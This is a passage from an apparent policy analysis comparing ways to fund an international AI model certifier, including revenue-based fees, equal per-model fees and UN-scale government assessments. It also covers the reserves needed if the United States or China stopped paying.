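If one government stops all payments, the certifier loses both that government's assessment and the fees from that country's developers. The amounts in the second and third columns are therefore also the shortfalls after twelve months. The last column gives the reserve needed to cover the larger shortfall if nobody else paid more and the certifier did not cut its spending.

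| Method | American payments | Chinese payments | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees by revenue | $96.4 million | $3.6 million | $96.4 million |
| Equal fee per model | $60 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| UN scale, two states only | $52.4 million | $47.6 million | $52.4 million |
| Mixture, two states only | $56.2 million | $43.8 million | $56.2 million |
| UN scale, all UN members | $22 million | $20 million | $22 million |
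| Mixture, all UN members | $41 million | $30 million | $41 million |

In the last two rows other countries pay the remaining $58 million and $29 million.

#### Fees by revenue

A fee based on revenue would make the certifier almost entirely American-funded. Anthropic would pay about $61 million, OpenAI about $36 million and the four Chinese developers an average of less than $1 million each. This result does not depend much on the guess about Chinese revenue. If the four Chinese developers had earned a combined $3 billion in the quarter instead of $1 billion, the American companies would still pay 90 percent of the fees.

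The companies could afford the fee, which would take about nine cents of every $100 in sales. The difficulty is political. American developers would pay 96 percent of the budget and would probably expect more influence than their Chinese competitors, and Beijing would expect them to get it. If the Chinese developers withdrew, the certifier would lose only $3.6 million in fees, but it would have no Chinese models to certify.

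Including the large groups could change the balance between companies more than between countries. A certifier would first have to decide whether to count Google's advertising income or the income from Alibaba's online shops. Anthropic and OpenAI account for sales through partners differently, so the certifier would need its own accounting rule.

#### Equal fees

An equal fee of $10 million per model is simpler and fits the principle of equal payment for equal work, but it would take a much larger share of the Chinese developers' revenue. At $1 billion a year each, they would pay 1 percent, while Anthropic would pay $30 million, or about 0.04 percent. Beijing might be tempted to reimburse the Chinese developers.

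The split also depends on how many models each company submits. If the Chinese developers submitted two models each and the American developers still submitted six in total, China's share would rise from 40 to 57 percent even if its industry stayed the same size. A developer could lower its bill by releasing fewer versions, or by arguing that an update was too small to count as a new model.

#### Assessments on two states

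If the two governments split the bill, their shares would be nearly equal, and neither could claim that the other had bought control. This method needs the smallest reserve of those that use only American and Chinese money. But it depends on an annual vote in the US Congress, and it gives other governments no reason to recognise the certificate as partly their own.

### Surviving a year without one government

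Mixing fees and assessments does little to spread the risk if both come from the same two countries. As the table shows, the required reserve falls only from $60 million to $56.2 million, because either government can stop its own contribution and its developers' fees together. Bringing in other states helps much more. If every UN member paid on the UN scale, the certifier could withstand losing all American money with a reserve of $22 million.

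All UN members are unlikely to join, and a smaller group would each pay a higher share. If the members, including the United States and China, accounted for 80 percent of the UN scale, the American share would be 27.5 percent instead of 22, and the certifier would need a reserve of $27.5 million. That is still about half of what it would need with only two members.

The certifier could also reduce its spending, since it would not have to examine the missing models. In the equal-fee case, suppose $4 million of each $10 million fee pays for rented chips and travel that the certifier can cancel. Losing the six American models would then save $24 million, and the necessary reserve would fall from $60 million to $36 million. Saving on staff would be much harder, because laid-off examiners might not be available when payments resumed.

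A 10 percent surcharge would bring in $10 million a year, so the certifier would need about two years to build a reserve of $22 million, six years to reach $60 million and almost ten years to reach $96.4 million. A founding grant would be quicker, but it would have to come from someone both governments trusted. The certifier would also have to keep the money where neither government could easily freeze it.

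#### A late payment in an ordinary year

A certifier funded by assessments needs some reserve even when nobody refuses to pay, because governments may pay late. Under the two-state method, China might pay its $47.6 million in January and the United States might pay in October, as it often has at the UN. The certifier would have spent $75 million by the end of September, leaving it $27.4 million short. If China also waited until October, the shortfall would be the full $75 million.

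Interest on late payments would give governments little reason to pay on time. Under the postal union's rule, a state that paid a $52.4 million contribution a year late would owe about $2 million extra. Charging developers a fee before each examination would avoid most of this problem, which is a practical reason to fund the certifier at least partly through fees.

#### Keeping the two streams apart

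A government might withhold its assessed contribution but still let its companies pay fees. This would be the most likely way for American funding to fall short if Congress objected to paying but the White House was content to let developers buy certificates. In the last row of the table, the United States owes $11 million as a member state and its developers pay $30 million in fees. If Congress refused to pay the $11 million, a reserve of that size would cover the shortfall for the year.

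This works only if the founding agreement treats the two debts separately. A certifier could suspend the vote of a state that falls behind, as the UN can. If it also refused to examine that state's developers, it would lose the $30 million in fees, and customers abroad would no longer have a current certificate for the American models they use.
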